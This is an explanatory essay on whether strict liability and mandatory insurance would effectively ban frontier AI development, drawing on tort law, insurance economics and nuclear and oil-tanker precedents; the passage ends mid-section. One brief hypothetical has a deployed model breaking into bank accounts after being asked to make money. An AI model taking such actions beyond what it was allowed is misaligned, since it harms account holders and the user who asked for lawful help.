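# Whether strict liability and mandatory insurance would amount to a ban on advanced AI development

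## Liability, insurance and what would count as a ban

Tort law determines when someone who causes an accident must pay the people it injures. Some legal scholars and campaigners want it to make frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, pay for the harm their models cause even when nobody was careless. Some would also require these companies to carry insurance for that harm. Critics reply that no insurer would sell the cover, or that no company could bear the potential liability, so the rules would end frontier development without any legislature having voted to end it. They argue that this amounts to a de facto ban, a rule that permits an activity on paper but sets a condition that no one, or almost no one, can meet.

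Nuclear operators, tanker owners and vaccine makers have all faced similar rules or liability risks, with different results. Comparing them with AI developers requires some legal and insurance terms, and a test for what counts as stopping an activity.

### Negligence and strict liability

Two liability rules cover most accidents. Under negligence, an injurer pays only if he took less care than the standard a court sets (due care). Under strict liability, he pays for the harm he causes, however careful he was. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey by a Harvard Law School economist, describes negligence as the dominant rule. Courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

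In common law, this category is called abnormally dangerous activities. A contractor who blasts rock beside a road owes damages to a driver hit by the rubble, even if the contractor took every reasonable precaution. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), courts deciding whether to add an activity to the category weigh the size of the risk, how far reasonable care can reduce it, the activity's value to society and how common it is. The paper suggests that frontier AI could conceivably qualify, since few firms develop it and the harm might be unusually large. But courts rarely add activities to the category, and they typically decline to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object once it has left the manufacturer's hands. This limit on manufacturers' liability matters a good deal for AI because much of the feared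 harm would come after release.

### What American law already makes a developer pay for

An injured person can sue an AI company without any new statute. Tort liability applies by default unless a legislature has provided otherwise, as Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out, and no American law exempts software in general. Section 230, a federal statute, protects websites only from liability for what third parties post on them.

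Ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, concluded in 2026. A developer owes reasonable care to anyone whom its work foreseeably puts at risk of physical injury or property damage. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe three situations in which it could plausibly have to pay:

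- Researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines.
- A user asks a released model to make money, and the model breaks into bank accounts to do it.
- A company releases a system without reasonable safeguards, and a criminal uses it to build a worm that he could not have built alone.

Liability for misuse is the least certain. A developer is usually not liable for a stranger's crime that it could not have foreseen, but AI companies have publicly warned about misuse, which makes it hard for them to argue that they could not foresee it. Still, American states have split over whether gun makers are liable for shootings, and they could split over AI in the same way.

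Existing negligence law also has gaps. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless, and a chatbot that draws a child into sexualised conversation and leaves her severely distressed. Under settled doctrine, the developer would not be liable for negligence in either case, because the duty of care covers purely financial or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. Product liability law, some of which imposes strict liability, might fill some of these gaps, but no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service.

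Lawsuits have raised these questions but not settled them. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case against the company behind the Character.AI chatbot. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle it along with four related suits, so no jury will decide in that case what care the company owed. California has barred defendants from claiming in their defense that an AI system acted autonomously, and it has given people a right to sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. The American Law Institute, whose restatements of the law many judges follow, has a project on the subject with Ramakrishnan as one of its reporters, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*.

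### What strict liability would add

Strict liability would mainly make developers pay for the risk that remains after they have done everything a court would require under negligence law. Weil, a law professor who wants courts to treat frontier AI like blasting, illustrates this gap with a driving example in his 2024 essay *Your AI Breaks It?*. If he runs someone over, the court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether he needed so large a vehicle. He argues that a developer that runs the standard tests before release will likewise probably owe nothing when someone gets round its safeguards and runs an enormous scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. Van der Merwe and colleagues, however, think it is unclear how courts will define a developer's duty of care.

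Under strict liability, a victim would also not have to prove carelessness, but she would still have to prove causation. If a criminal used an AI system to steal her bank password, she may never learn that AI was involved.

Scholars also disagree about whether strict liability would make companies more willing to study their models' dangers. Under negligence, a company may avoid such research for fear of creating evidence against itself, and van der Merwe and colleagues list strict liability for certain risks as one possible remedy. Ramakrishnan, writing alone two years later, expects tort liability to discourage this research under any liability rule, and for that reason wants regulation that applies before harm occurs.

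### How liability insurance works

A firm that fears a large judgment can buy liability insurance. It pays a yearly premium, and the insurer pays any damages up to a coverage limit. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1m in harm. Uninsured, he would pay $1,000 on average, because he cannot pay more than he owns. If the law requires him to buy $500,000 of cover, he pays a premium of $5,000, a premium rate of 1% of the limit. This price is actuarially fair, meaning it equals the insurer's expected payout. Real insurers charge more, to cover their expenses, their profit and the capital they must hold in case the loss occurs.

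An insurance policy can pay out less than its limit suggests, because a per-claim limit can apply once to many lawsuits over the same event. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of a technology company with a $5m limit per claim. If the company suffers one data breach and its customers file 50 lawsuits, the insurer owes $5m in total. Policies also contain exclusions, which are clauses that remove cover for a named kind of loss. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure.

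Capacity is the total cover that insurers are willing and able to sell for a given risk. Trout, who works for a firm in the AI insurance business, estimates that capacity for a single company is at most $20bn. This is a rough inference from the largest policies he could find, which were airline and nuclear policies, but an error of several billion would not change what follows.

A firm can also set up a captive, an insurance company that it owns. Unless the captive buys coverage from outside insurers, the loss stays within the firm's group of companies. A law that accepts captives is therefore much easier to comply with than one that requires an independent insurer, but it protects victims less.

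### Firms that cannot pay

Liability influences a firm through what the firm can lose. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed people and firms that are judgment-proof, meaning they could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would cost him $100,000 as if it would cost him $30,000. An electricity company with $100m in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, since $100m is the most it can lose.

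A firm that couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause also has little reason to insure. If someone with $30,000 in assets buys cover for a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium pays for liability that would never have fallen on him. In Shavell's model, a buyer who is indifferent to risk takes out no insurance. This is the economic argument for compulsory insurance, which converts a loss the firm could never pay at once into a premium it can pay every year.

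Compulsory insurance does not always make a firm more careful. In the model, a fully insured firm takes the right amount of care if the insurer can observe its precautions and set the premium accordingly. Otherwise it takes none, because nothing it does affects its premium or its losses.

Whether a developer is judgment-proof depends on the size of the claim. Trout considers it extremely unlikely that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would be unable to pay a $20bn judgment, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions. He is less sure of start-ups, whose assets are mostly staff, brand and algorithms. Weil expects an accident that killed a million people to bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Beyond that point, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse the accident could be.

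### Care and activity: an invented example

Care level is how cautiously a firm does something, and activity level is how much of it the firm does, including whether it does it at all. For a driver, speed is part of care level and mileage is activity level.

In Shavell's model, a firm decides how much care to take and whether to go ahead with an activity. Let *x* be the cost of care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident given that care, *h* the harm, *y* the firm's assets and *g* its gain from the activity. Society does best when the firm picks the *x* that minimises *x + p(x)h* and goes ahead only if *g* is at least that minimum. A strictly liable firm instead minimises *x + p(x)·min(y, h)*, because it can pay no more than *y*, and it goes ahead whenever *g* is at least that smaller sum.

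The following figures are invented. A project earns $2bn a year and has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $500bn in harm. A precaution costing $100m a year would halve that chance. The table compares a firm that has $50bn in assets with one that would bear the whole loss, first at a yearly risk of 0.1% and then at 1%.

| Yearly chance of disaster | Firm | Expected yearly bill without the precaution | Expected yearly bill with it, including its cost | Decision |
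|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Has $50bn | $50m | $125m | Skips the precaution, goes ahead |
| 0.1% | Bears the whole loss | $500m | $350m | Takes the precaution, goes ahead |
| 1% | Has $50bn | $500m | $350m | Takes the precaution, goes ahead |
| 1% | Bears the whole loss | $5bn | $2.6bn | Stops |

At the lower risk, the two firms differ only in whether they take the precaution. The $50bn firm doesn't, because the precaution would reduce its expected damages by only $25m, a quarter of what it costs. The other firm does, because it saves $250m. Both firms continue the project, and both should, because it is worth $1.65bn a year even after subtracting the cost of the precaution and the remaining risk.

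At the higher risk, the firms differ in whether they continue the project. The $50bn firm now takes the precaution, so an inspector would find nothing wrong with its safety practice. But it still continues the project, which costs society $600m a year more than it earns. Only the firm that bears the whole loss gives the project up.

Negligence would not stop the project at the 1% risk, however wealthy the firm. If a court regards the precaution as due care, a firm that takes it owes nothing if disaster strikes. The firm therefore spends $100m, keeps $1.9bn and leaves other people with an expected loss of $2.5bn a year. Shavell identifies this flaw in negligence, which can lead firms to take the right care but still do too much of the activity.

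Considering only the incentive to take care, negligence works better than strict liability for firms that cannot pay in full. The precaution halves a firm's expected bill under strict liability but removes it entirely under negligence. At the 0.1% risk, a firm would therefore need $200bn in assets for the precaution to be worth buying under strict liability, but only $100bn under negligence. Shavell proves this result in general.

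### Three ways a rule can stop an activity

The same invented project shows how a liability or insurance rule could shut something down, and whether it should have.

One way is that nobody sells the required cover and the law accepts no substitute. Take the project at the 0.1% risk, where it is plainly worth doing, and suppose that the law demands a $500bn policy. On Trout's estimate no company can buy more than $20bn of cover, so the project stops. But most of the American statutes that Shavell examined let a party make up a shortfall in cover with its own assets. Other laws might accept a captive insurer, an industry pool or a public fund, or require less cover. An uninsurable activity is therefore in effect prohibited only where the law requires cover and allows no substitute.

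Asset requirements can also wrongly exclude people who could pay for the risk they create. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but whose expected damage is about $100,000. A rule that its owner must hold $2m would exclude people who have less than that but could easily pay the $100,000.

Insurers may instead offer the cover at a price above what the activity earns. With the precaution in place, the lower-risk project has $1.9bn a year left to spend on insurance, which is 0.38% of a $500bn limit. The expected loss is 0.05% of the limit, so the firm could pay more than seven times the fair price and still break even. If the premium exceeded $1.9bn, the firm would close. The price can be high because the danger is great, and at the 1% risk even a fair premium would be $2.5bn. It can also be high because the insurer doesn't know how great the danger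 is and charges extra for that uncertainty. Shavell reasons that premiums never wrongly drive out firms that can borrow against their future earnings, but his model assumes that premiums are fair.

Even if the law requires no insurance, owners and lenders might withdraw because the exposure frightens them. Owners of the $50bn firm at the lower risk would probably stay, since they face an expected loss of $50m a year against earnings of $2bn. They might leave if they thought the risk far higher than it is, or if the firm also owned profitable businesses that a single judgment could take. Lenders have a separate reason to leave, because they would lose money if the firm were ruined but don't share in its profits.

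Any of the three can stop development, justifiably or not. The rule has worked as intended if a firm closes because the harm it can expect to cause exceeds the good it does, even if the whole industry closes with it. But a firm may be willing to pay for its expected harm and still close because no one will sell it a policy at anything near that price. The cause is then a missing insurance market, and a legislature could provide the cover or change the requirement while still making the firm pay for its expected harm.

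An activity's benefit to society can differ from what it earns. If the public gained another $1bn a year from the project at the 1% risk, its total benefit of $3bn would exceed its cost of $2.6bn. A firm that bore the whole loss and counted every cost correctly would then still be wrong to stop. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry about strict liability for this reason. Weil answers that developers and their customers, who would pay higher prices, should be willing to continue at roughly the same pace until expected liability begins to rival the benefits. This argument is persuasive for benefits a developer can charge for, but much less persuasive for other benefits.

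Observers of a real industry do not know the probabilities, so they have to infer what stopped an activity from what happened when the rules changed. If the activity resumes once a government sells insurance at a price that matches the expected loss, the lack of insurance was probably what had stopped it. A liability cap, a legal maximum on what the liable party must pay, is harder to interpret. It removes the exposure that no insurer would cover, but it also relieves the firm of paying for part of the harm it is expected to cause. An activity that returns under a cap may have been worth doing all along, or it may be going ahead only because someone else now carries the risk.

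## Nuclear power in the United States, Japan and India

American nuclear power is the standard example of an industry that fear of liability held back until the government capped that liability. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the federal government's monopoly on reactors by letting private companies own and run them under licence. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes power companies and their suppliers as wary of the new business because a severe accident could produce claims far larger than any insurance they could buy. Both groups indicated that they would probably stay out unless the law limited their liability. An executive of General Electric, which made reactors, was among the witnesses who expressed this view to Congress in 1957.

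In the same year Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor might cause 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7bn of property damage. American insurers had formed a pool in 1956 that offered $60m of cover for reactors. No other American industry had ever been able to buy more than $15m, but $60m was less than 1% of Brookhaven's estimate for property damage alone.

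Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of September 1957. An operator had to buy the $60m of cover that private insurers could offer, the government chose to commit the next $500m, and nobody owed anything beyond the total of $560m. In Brookhaven's worst case, that would have covered 8% of the property damage and left nothing for deaths or injuries.

The Act also protected suppliers. Victims could still sue the company that designed a faulty valve, but the operator's insurance and the government's indemnity covered anyone found liable. Insurers wanted this as much as suppliers did, because if every supplier had bought its own policy, the same insurers might have had to pay several times for one accident, and they would have offered each customer less coverage.

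Strict liability came later, in 1966. Many states still made victims prove fault, so Congress required operators and their insurers to give up most of their legal defences after a severe accident. Victims of such an accident now have to prove only an injury, its cost and its cause. For smaller incidents, state law still largely decides what a victim must prove.

### Whether insurance was missing in 1957

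People in the debate over AI draw different lessons from this history. Trout writes that utilities largely refused to enter the market without affordable insurance, and that insurers pooled their capacity in exchange for the Act. Weil stresses that the pools priced insurance for reactors that had never melted down.

The dates support part of each account. Insurers formed their pool a year before the Act, so they were willing to price the risk of an accident that had never happened. But they sold their first policy to a reactor operator only in September 1958, after the cap had become law. Nobody knows whether they would have sold the same $60m of cover to a company with unlimited liability. Private insurers certainly did not cover the next few billion dollars, and none has done so since.

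Companies therefore stayed out of nuclear power in 1957 because losses beyond their insurance could have taken everything else they owned, not because the insurance requirements were impossible to meet or the available cover was too expensive. General Electric could have put all of its many other businesses at risk by selling a reactor.

The companies had a reason to say they needed a cap even if they did not, because they stood to gain from it. They have made the same argument at almost every renewal of the Act. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2021), the industry's trade body, told the Energy Department that contractors would be much less likely to take part without the protection. Congress has never let the cap lapse for existing plants, so nobody has seen what the companies would do without it.

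There is better evidence on the government indemnity, because Congress gradually withdrew it. From 1965 each extra dollar of private cover reduced the indemnity by a dollar. In 1975 Congress made the owners of large reactors promise to pay up to $5m per reactor if an accident anywhere in the industry exceeded the private cover. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, those promises reached $400m. Together with $160m of private insurance, they covered the whole $560m, and the indemnity for large reactors ended.

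Owners kept running their plants, and they accepted much larger obligations when Congress raised the sum to $63m per reactor in 1988 and $95.8m in 2005. By 2020 the cap was $13.4bn, compared with about $5bn for the original cap in 2019 prices. So the industry could operate without public money and with considerably more liability than the 1957 law had placed on it. Whether it could operate without any cap is unknown.

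### What happens after an accident today

The money now comes in layers, which the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* set out in July 2025.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Primary policy | American Nuclear Insurers, the insurers' pool | $500m per site |
| Retrospective payments | Every reactor owner, up to about $158m per reactor | About $15bn |
| Surcharge | Every reactor owner, up to about $7.9m more per reactor | About $750m |
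| Above the cap | No one is obliged to pay; Congress must consider relief | None set |

Suppose an accident causes $5bn of damage to the public. The insurance pool pays the first $500m under the policy for that site. The owners of the 95 reactors in the scheme pay the other $4.5bn, or about $47m per reactor, even for reactors thousands of miles away. An annual limit, which was $20.5m per reactor in 2020 and rises with inflation, would spread these payments over two or three years.

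If the damage is $20bn, every owner pays the full $158m and the surcharge. Together with the primary policy, this raises about $16.3bn, leaving $3.7bn of claims uncovered. Congress promised in 1975 to take whatever action it found necessary in such a case, and in 1988 it made full compensation its stated goal, but neither promise commits it to a sum. Victims can't claim on their own insurance, because all American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. A federal court would decide which claims to pay first.

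The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the retrospective layer as self-insurance by the industry. It needs almost no capital in advance, because owners pay only after a disaster, apart from a flat annual fee to maintain the arrangement ($30,000 per reactor in 2019). Private insurers cover only about 3% of the total, and their pool passes some of that risk back to the industry through a mutual that the utilities own.

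This arrangement depends on the owners being able to pay. Arceneaux and colleagues tested the finances of selected companies and concluded that they could afford between $20m and $50m per reactor in a year. Above $50m, smaller companies and those with several reactors might fail to pay. The pool would advance money for owners who defaulted, but only up to $30m per accident. The scheme also shrinks whenever a reactor leaves it. The country had 110 operating reactors in 1996 and 94 in 2020.

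Congress requires operators of large reactors to carry the maximum insurance that private insurers will sell "at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms". Because the requirement rises and falls with the market, it avoids the most obvious way compulsory insurance could become a ban, which is to demand more cover than insurers will sell. Reactors below 10 megawatts of heat need between $1m and $2.5m of cover. Universities and other non-profit educational institutions need none, and the government indemnifies them for losses above $250,000. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to the end of 2065.

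### Three Mile Island

The scheme has faced one major accident. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident caused no detectable harm to health, but the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children nearby to leave. Insurance adjusters advanced them living expenses and asked them to return any unspent money. People returned several thousand dollars. The pool also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages.

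Lawsuits continued until 2003. The pool paid about $71m, of which $42m went to claimants and $29m to legal and other expenses. That was roughly half of the $140m policy in force at the time of the accident, so no other reactor owner had to contribute. Insurers kept covering reactors after the accident. They raised the limit to $160m that year and increased prices only modestly.

Cleaning up the reactor itself cost far more, about $973m over 12 years, and liability insurance does not cover damage to the operator's own plant. The NRC therefore began to require separate insurance for stabilising and decontaminating a damaged reactor, and the minimum is now $1.06bn. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by the utilities, is the only company that sells it.

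Three Mile Island is weak evidence that the larger scheme would work. It tested the insurance pool's ability to handle claims, but not the reactor owners' promise to pay for one another's accidents, which no accident has triggered. Most of the pool's other work has been handling lawsuits over alleged radiation exposure. From 1957 to 2018 it handled claims over 243 alleged incidents and paid about $522m, with legal expenses nearly two and a half times payments to claimants. Ten class actions accounted for more than three quarters of the expenses.

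### How the insurers inspect and rate plants

American Nuclear Insurers is a joint underwriting association whose members, 23 insurers in 2019, share the premiums and losses on every policy. Each insurer is responsible only for its own share. The association has no competitors in nuclear liability.

There have been too few nuclear accidents for the pool to base premiums on accident statistics, as motor insurers do, so its underwriters use judgement. They consider a reactor's type, use, size, containment and operating record, as well as the number of people and the value of property nearby. Size and location usually matter most. Engineers also inspect the plants, and the pool adds a surcharge for those they rate poorly. According to Trout, these ratings correlate with the NRC's reports and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private, so they appear to reflect real differences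 between plants.

The premiums are small. A site with one reactor paid about $1.1m in 2025 for its $500m limit, a premium rate of 0.22%, and it may get much of this back. The pool puts about 75% of each premium into a reserve, holds it for ten years and then returns whatever has not been spent on claims. In 2018 it refunded 70% of the premiums paid in 2008. With a refund of that size, the final cost of cover would be below 0.07% of the limit, although the insurers keep the interest.

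Trout argues that insurers have estimated the danger well. He cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The best-known government estimate at the time was once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure closer to the truth.

But a premium also covers expenses, profit and a charge for uncertainty. An insurer that did not know how often reactors failed, and so charged a high price to be safe, would have looked just as accurate in 1981. The estimate also concerns damage to a reactor's core, which can happen without injuring anyone outside the plant, as it did at Three Mile Island. It is little evidence of whether insurers can price the much rarer accident that contaminates a region. Insurers have never had to price that accident, because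 their policies stop at $500m.

The pool's members appear to have grown more confident within that limit. In 1998 they kept 31% of the risk on each policy and passed the rest to other insurers around the world. By 2019 they kept 66%, and the utilities' mutual took another 27%. Several members left after the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and one left after the Fukushima accident in Japan, but the pool kept raising its limits. The latest increase, from $450m to $500m, took effect in January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society.

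However, inflation accounts for all the growth. The original $60m was worth $546m in 2019 prices, more than the $450m the pool offered that year. More than sixty years of inspections and mostly profitable business made insurers more willing to keep this risk, but not to cover a larger accident.

The industry also polices itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which a utility must belong to if it wants to join the mutual. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) describes a case in which a utility ignored the institute's warnings. The institute took the warnings to the utility's board and the NRC, and the company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Owners have good reason to support this policing, since each could owe up to $166m per reactor for another owner's mistake.

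### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act object that its cap on liability lets reactor owners run a risk without paying for all of it. Arceneaux and colleagues reply that the Act has achieved its aims at negligible cost to the public, but they are referring mainly to the indemnity that ended in 1982. A cap can be worth a great deal to an owner even in years when the government spends nothing, just as insurance has value in years without a claim.

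Reactor operators' own studies of the most severe accidents put the economic cost outside the plant at between $6bn and $57bn. The current scheme would cover the lowest estimate in full but less than a third of the highest. Fukushima caused more than $200bn of damage in total, though the NRC considers such an accident unlikely in the United States.

The value of the subsidy depends on the probability of a major accident, which nobody knows. Suppose an accident costs $200bn, $184bn of it above the cap. If a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing it each year, the cap is worth $184,000 a year to that reactor's owner. At one in 100,000 it is worth $1.84m, more than the whole premium for the primary policy, and at one in 10,000 it is worth $18.4m. These probabilities are illustrative. A large reactor can sell several hundred million dollars' worth of electricity a year, so most owners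 could pay the two lower sums. Paying $18.4m a year might close plants that already struggle to compete with cheap natural gas.

If the smaller figures are right, American reactors would have been worth building even if their owners had paid for the full expected harm. The obstacle in 1957 was that no one would sell the owners insurance at anything close to that price. If the larger figures are right, the liability cap has kept some reactors open that should have closed. The building boom after 1957 isn't evidence for either set of figures, because companies would have built under the cap in either case.

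Critics can also overstate what unlimited liability would achieve. A company with $10bn in assets cannot pay $200bn, even if it is liable for that much. Trout argues that a company pays more if its liability is capped well above its assets and backed by compulsory insurance. The American scheme achieves this for many utilities by drawing on funds from the whole industry. The argument is weaker for suppliers, because a large manufacturer could pay billions for a defective reactor, but the Act makes the operators and their insurers pay instead.

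### Unlimited liability in Japan

Japan's Act on Compensation for Nuclear Damage, passed in 1961, makes the operator strictly liable for a nuclear accident, without limit, and exempts its suppliers from liability. But operators must carry only a limited amount of cover, which Arceneaux and colleagues put at about $1.1bn, a twelfth of the American total at the time. Operators could meet this requirement, and by 2011 Japan had 54 commercial reactors.

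Japanese operators built nuclear plants under unlimited liability, which the American companies had claimed nobody would do, but they had reason to expect that they would not bear it alone. The 1961 law excuses them from liability after a natural disaster of exceptional severity. It also requires the government to help an operator whose liability exceeds its cover, if parliament agrees. The operators were also regional monopolies that could pass their costs on to customers, and their shareholders and lenders could reasonably assume that the state would not let a whole region's electricity supplier collapse.

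They were largely right. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked reactors at Fukushima Dai-ichi, a plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The compulsory cover came to roughly 0.5% of the eventual damage. The government did not excuse TEPCO, so it remained liable for all the damage, but it could not have paid and stayed in business.

The state therefore created a fund that gives TEPCO the money to compensate victims. TEPCO and the other nuclear operators pay into it every year, partly with money from their customers' electricity bills. In 2012 the government also put ¥1tn into TEPCO and took control of it. Shareholders lost most of their investment, though the company survived. Taxpayers bear the cost of lending the money and the risk that TEPCO never pays it all back.

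The Japanese case refutes the strongest version of the American claim, since companies invested for half a century under a law that exposed them to unlimited liability. It doesn't show what they would have done if they had expected to pay. They would have expected to pay only if the government had convinced investors before the accident that it would let the operator fail, which would have been hard to believe of a company that supplied Tokyo's electricity.

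Reactors stood idle across Japan after 2011 because the government imposed new safety rules and because courts and local opposition delayed restarts, not because of insurance or liability. The liability law stayed in place as operators restarted some of their reactors.

### Supplier liability in India

India did the reverse of Japan. Its Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010 capped an operator's liability at ₹15bn, about $330m at the time, but section 17(b) let the operator recover what it had paid from a supplier whose defective equipment or poor service had caused the accident. Most countries with nuclear power allow this only if the supplier has agreed to it in a contract or someone caused the damage on purpose.

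Much of this is a reaction to the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, where a gas leak at a pesticide plant run by an American company's Indian subsidiary killed thousands of people. Many Indians thought the company had paid too little, and Parliament did not want foreign reactor makers to be able to do the same after an accident.

General Electric and Westinghouse, the American reactor makers, objected to the law, and neither has built a reactor in India under it. The French have had a site at Jaitapur, on the west coast, for as long as the law has existed without starting construction. Indian governments have treated the law as an obstacle, but it is less clear that it kept these companies out, because their exposure was limited. An operator could recover only what it had paid, so a supplier's liability under section 17(b) could not exceed ₹15bn, a small fraction of the price of a large reactor. In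 2015 Indian insurers set up a pool of the same size, which offered cover to suppliers as well as to the operator.

Suppliers had more reason to fear section 46, which preserved claims under other Indian laws. They worried that victims could use it to sue them directly for unlimited sums. The government said in 2015 that the section did not allow this, but no court had confirmed that interpretation. Suppliers who couldn't be sure of the limit on their liability could not know how much insurance to buy.

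Other obstacles would have delayed these projects under any liability law. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017 after huge cost overruns on American reactors. The French manufacturer Areva ran into financial trouble and passed its reactor business to the utility EDF, which has struggled to agree on a price with India. Farmers and fishermen protested against several proposed sites. Until 2025 Indian law also allowed only state companies to run reactors, so a foreign firm could only sell equipment to a single customer that was determined to pay less.

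Russia's reactor projects in India are the best evidence that the 2010 Act was not a ban. Russia's state nuclear company was already building two reactors at Kudankulam when parliament passed the Act, and it has since begun four more there. India's own nuclear company also kept building Indian-designed reactors, with Indian suppliers who were also subject to section 17(b). However, a company owned by the Russian state can take risks that private shareholders would refuse, and may sell reactors partly for diplomatic reasons. The law probably deterred Western manufacturers, but there is no good reason to think they would have built much in those years without it.

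In December 2025 India replaced the 2010 Act with the SHANTI Act. An operator can now recover money from a supplier only if their written contract provides for it or someone caused the accident deliberately. The new law also ties the cap on an operator's liability to the size of the reactor and lets private companies own and run plants.

The reform also opened the market to private owners, so new foreign orders would not prove that supplier liability had been the barrier. A contract at Jaitapur would be better evidence, because the customer there is still the state company. If EDF signs at about the price it had already asked, fear of liability probably held it back, but if the talks keep stalling over the cost of electricity, liability was probably not the barrier.

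## Oil tankers and oil wells

American tanker traffic and Texas oil production were both well established when legislators required firms to prove they could pay for the damage they might do. Each requirement began on a known date, so its effect on the industry is easier to see than that of nuclear liability laws. Governments mostly wrote those laws before there was much of an industry to observe, or changed them together with other laws.

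### The certificate of financial responsibility

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled a huge amount of oil. The following year Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which made shipowners strictly liable for clean-up costs and damage, up to a limit that rose with the size of the ship. For a large tanker the limit was $1,200 per gross ton (a unit of a ship's volume). But it did not apply if the spill resulted from gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of safety rules, or if the owner failed to report the spill or help clean it up (*Deadline Near for Compliance with U.S. Oil Spill Liability Rule*, Oil & Gas Journal, 1994). Because of these exceptions, and because states could add liability of their own, a tanker owner's liability was potentially unlimited.

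An owner had to prove it could pay only a much smaller amount. To trade with the United States, a tanker needed a certificate of financial responsibility from the Coast Guard, which could turn away a ship without one. The certificate covered the federal limit plus $300 per ton under a separate law on hazardous substances. This came to $1,500 per ton for most tankers, according to Marine Link's *OPA 90 Update*, or $150m for a 100,000-ton ship. An owner with several ships needed only enough for the one with the highest requirement.

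Owners could qualify by buying insurance, obtaining a letter of credit from an American bank, or paying for a surety bond, which is a bonding company's promise to pay if the owner does not. They could also insure themselves if they had enough assets in the United States.

### Why the shipowners' clubs refused

Most of the world's shipowners insure their liabilities through mutual insurers called protection and indemnity clubs. In 1994 a club typically gave a tanker owner $500m of pollution cover, and the owner could buy another $200m. Each sum was far more than the certificate required. Admiral Robert Kramek, the Coast Guard's commandant, pointed out to Congress that the clubs had signed guarantees under earlier American pollution laws since 1970.

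The clubs refused to sign the new guarantees partly because the 1990 Act let victims sue a guarantor directly. A club ordinarily promises to reimburse its own member, and it can refuse if the member has broken the terms of the policy or gone bankrupt. A guarantor could not use those defences against victims. The clubs also feared that American courts would make them pay more than the sum they had guaranteed. Kramek called this fear false, because Congress had explicitly limited a guarantor's liability to that sum.

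The clubs were not persuaded. The West of England P&I Club told its members in *OPA 90* (1994) that its lawyers were concerned an American court might treat the club as a guarantor merely for confirming a member's insurance in writing. The club eventually agreed to give limited confirmations because some members urgently needed to keep trading with the United States.

Losing the usual defences was costly for insurers. The Water Quality Insurance Syndicate, which did sign guarantees for barges, complained about it at a June 1996 hearing, published by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure as *The Federal Requirements for Vessels to Obtain Evidence of Financial Responsibility* (1997). The syndicate's president said it had charged $100 or $200 to cover what the owner called a deck barge, then owed $10m when the vessel turned out to be an oil barge that had broken in half. His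 members nevertheless kept issuing guarantees. They had raised premiums by 600–700% overall since the Act, an increase that covered much wider liabilities as well as the guarantees.

### The predicted "train wreck"

Shipping companies said that nobody would replace the clubs and that maritime trade with the United States would stop when the rule took effect for tankers on 28 December 1994. People on both sides called this the "train wreck". One congressman said that oil transporters had six months to find cover or go out of business. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil companies' trade body, thought that about a third of tanker owners might qualify using their own assets or a bond, but could not see how the other two thirds of tanker capacity would.

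Two weeks before the deadline, this still looked possible. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Gambling with Oil Supply* (1994) reported an estimate by the investment bank Salomon Brothers that 20–25% of the tanker tonnage trading with the United States might lack certificates, which put at least 1.7m barrels of imports a day at risk. The Coast Guard had predicted that other guarantors would come forward. Kramek also suggested that some in the industry believed only a crisis would make Congress change the law, which gave them a reason to warn of one.

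Two new companies in Bermuda, Shoreline Mutual and First Line, came forward as guarantors. Shoreline at first offered to be a tanker's main pollution insurer, but most owners had already paid their clubs for that. It then offered to guarantee payment to victims from the first dollar but insure the owner only for losses above the club's cover. This nearly halved the price for a 20-year-old crude oil tanker, from 87 to 46 cents per ton of carrying capacity per voyage. First Line sold the guarantee without insuring the owner, who had to repay whatever First Line paid out.

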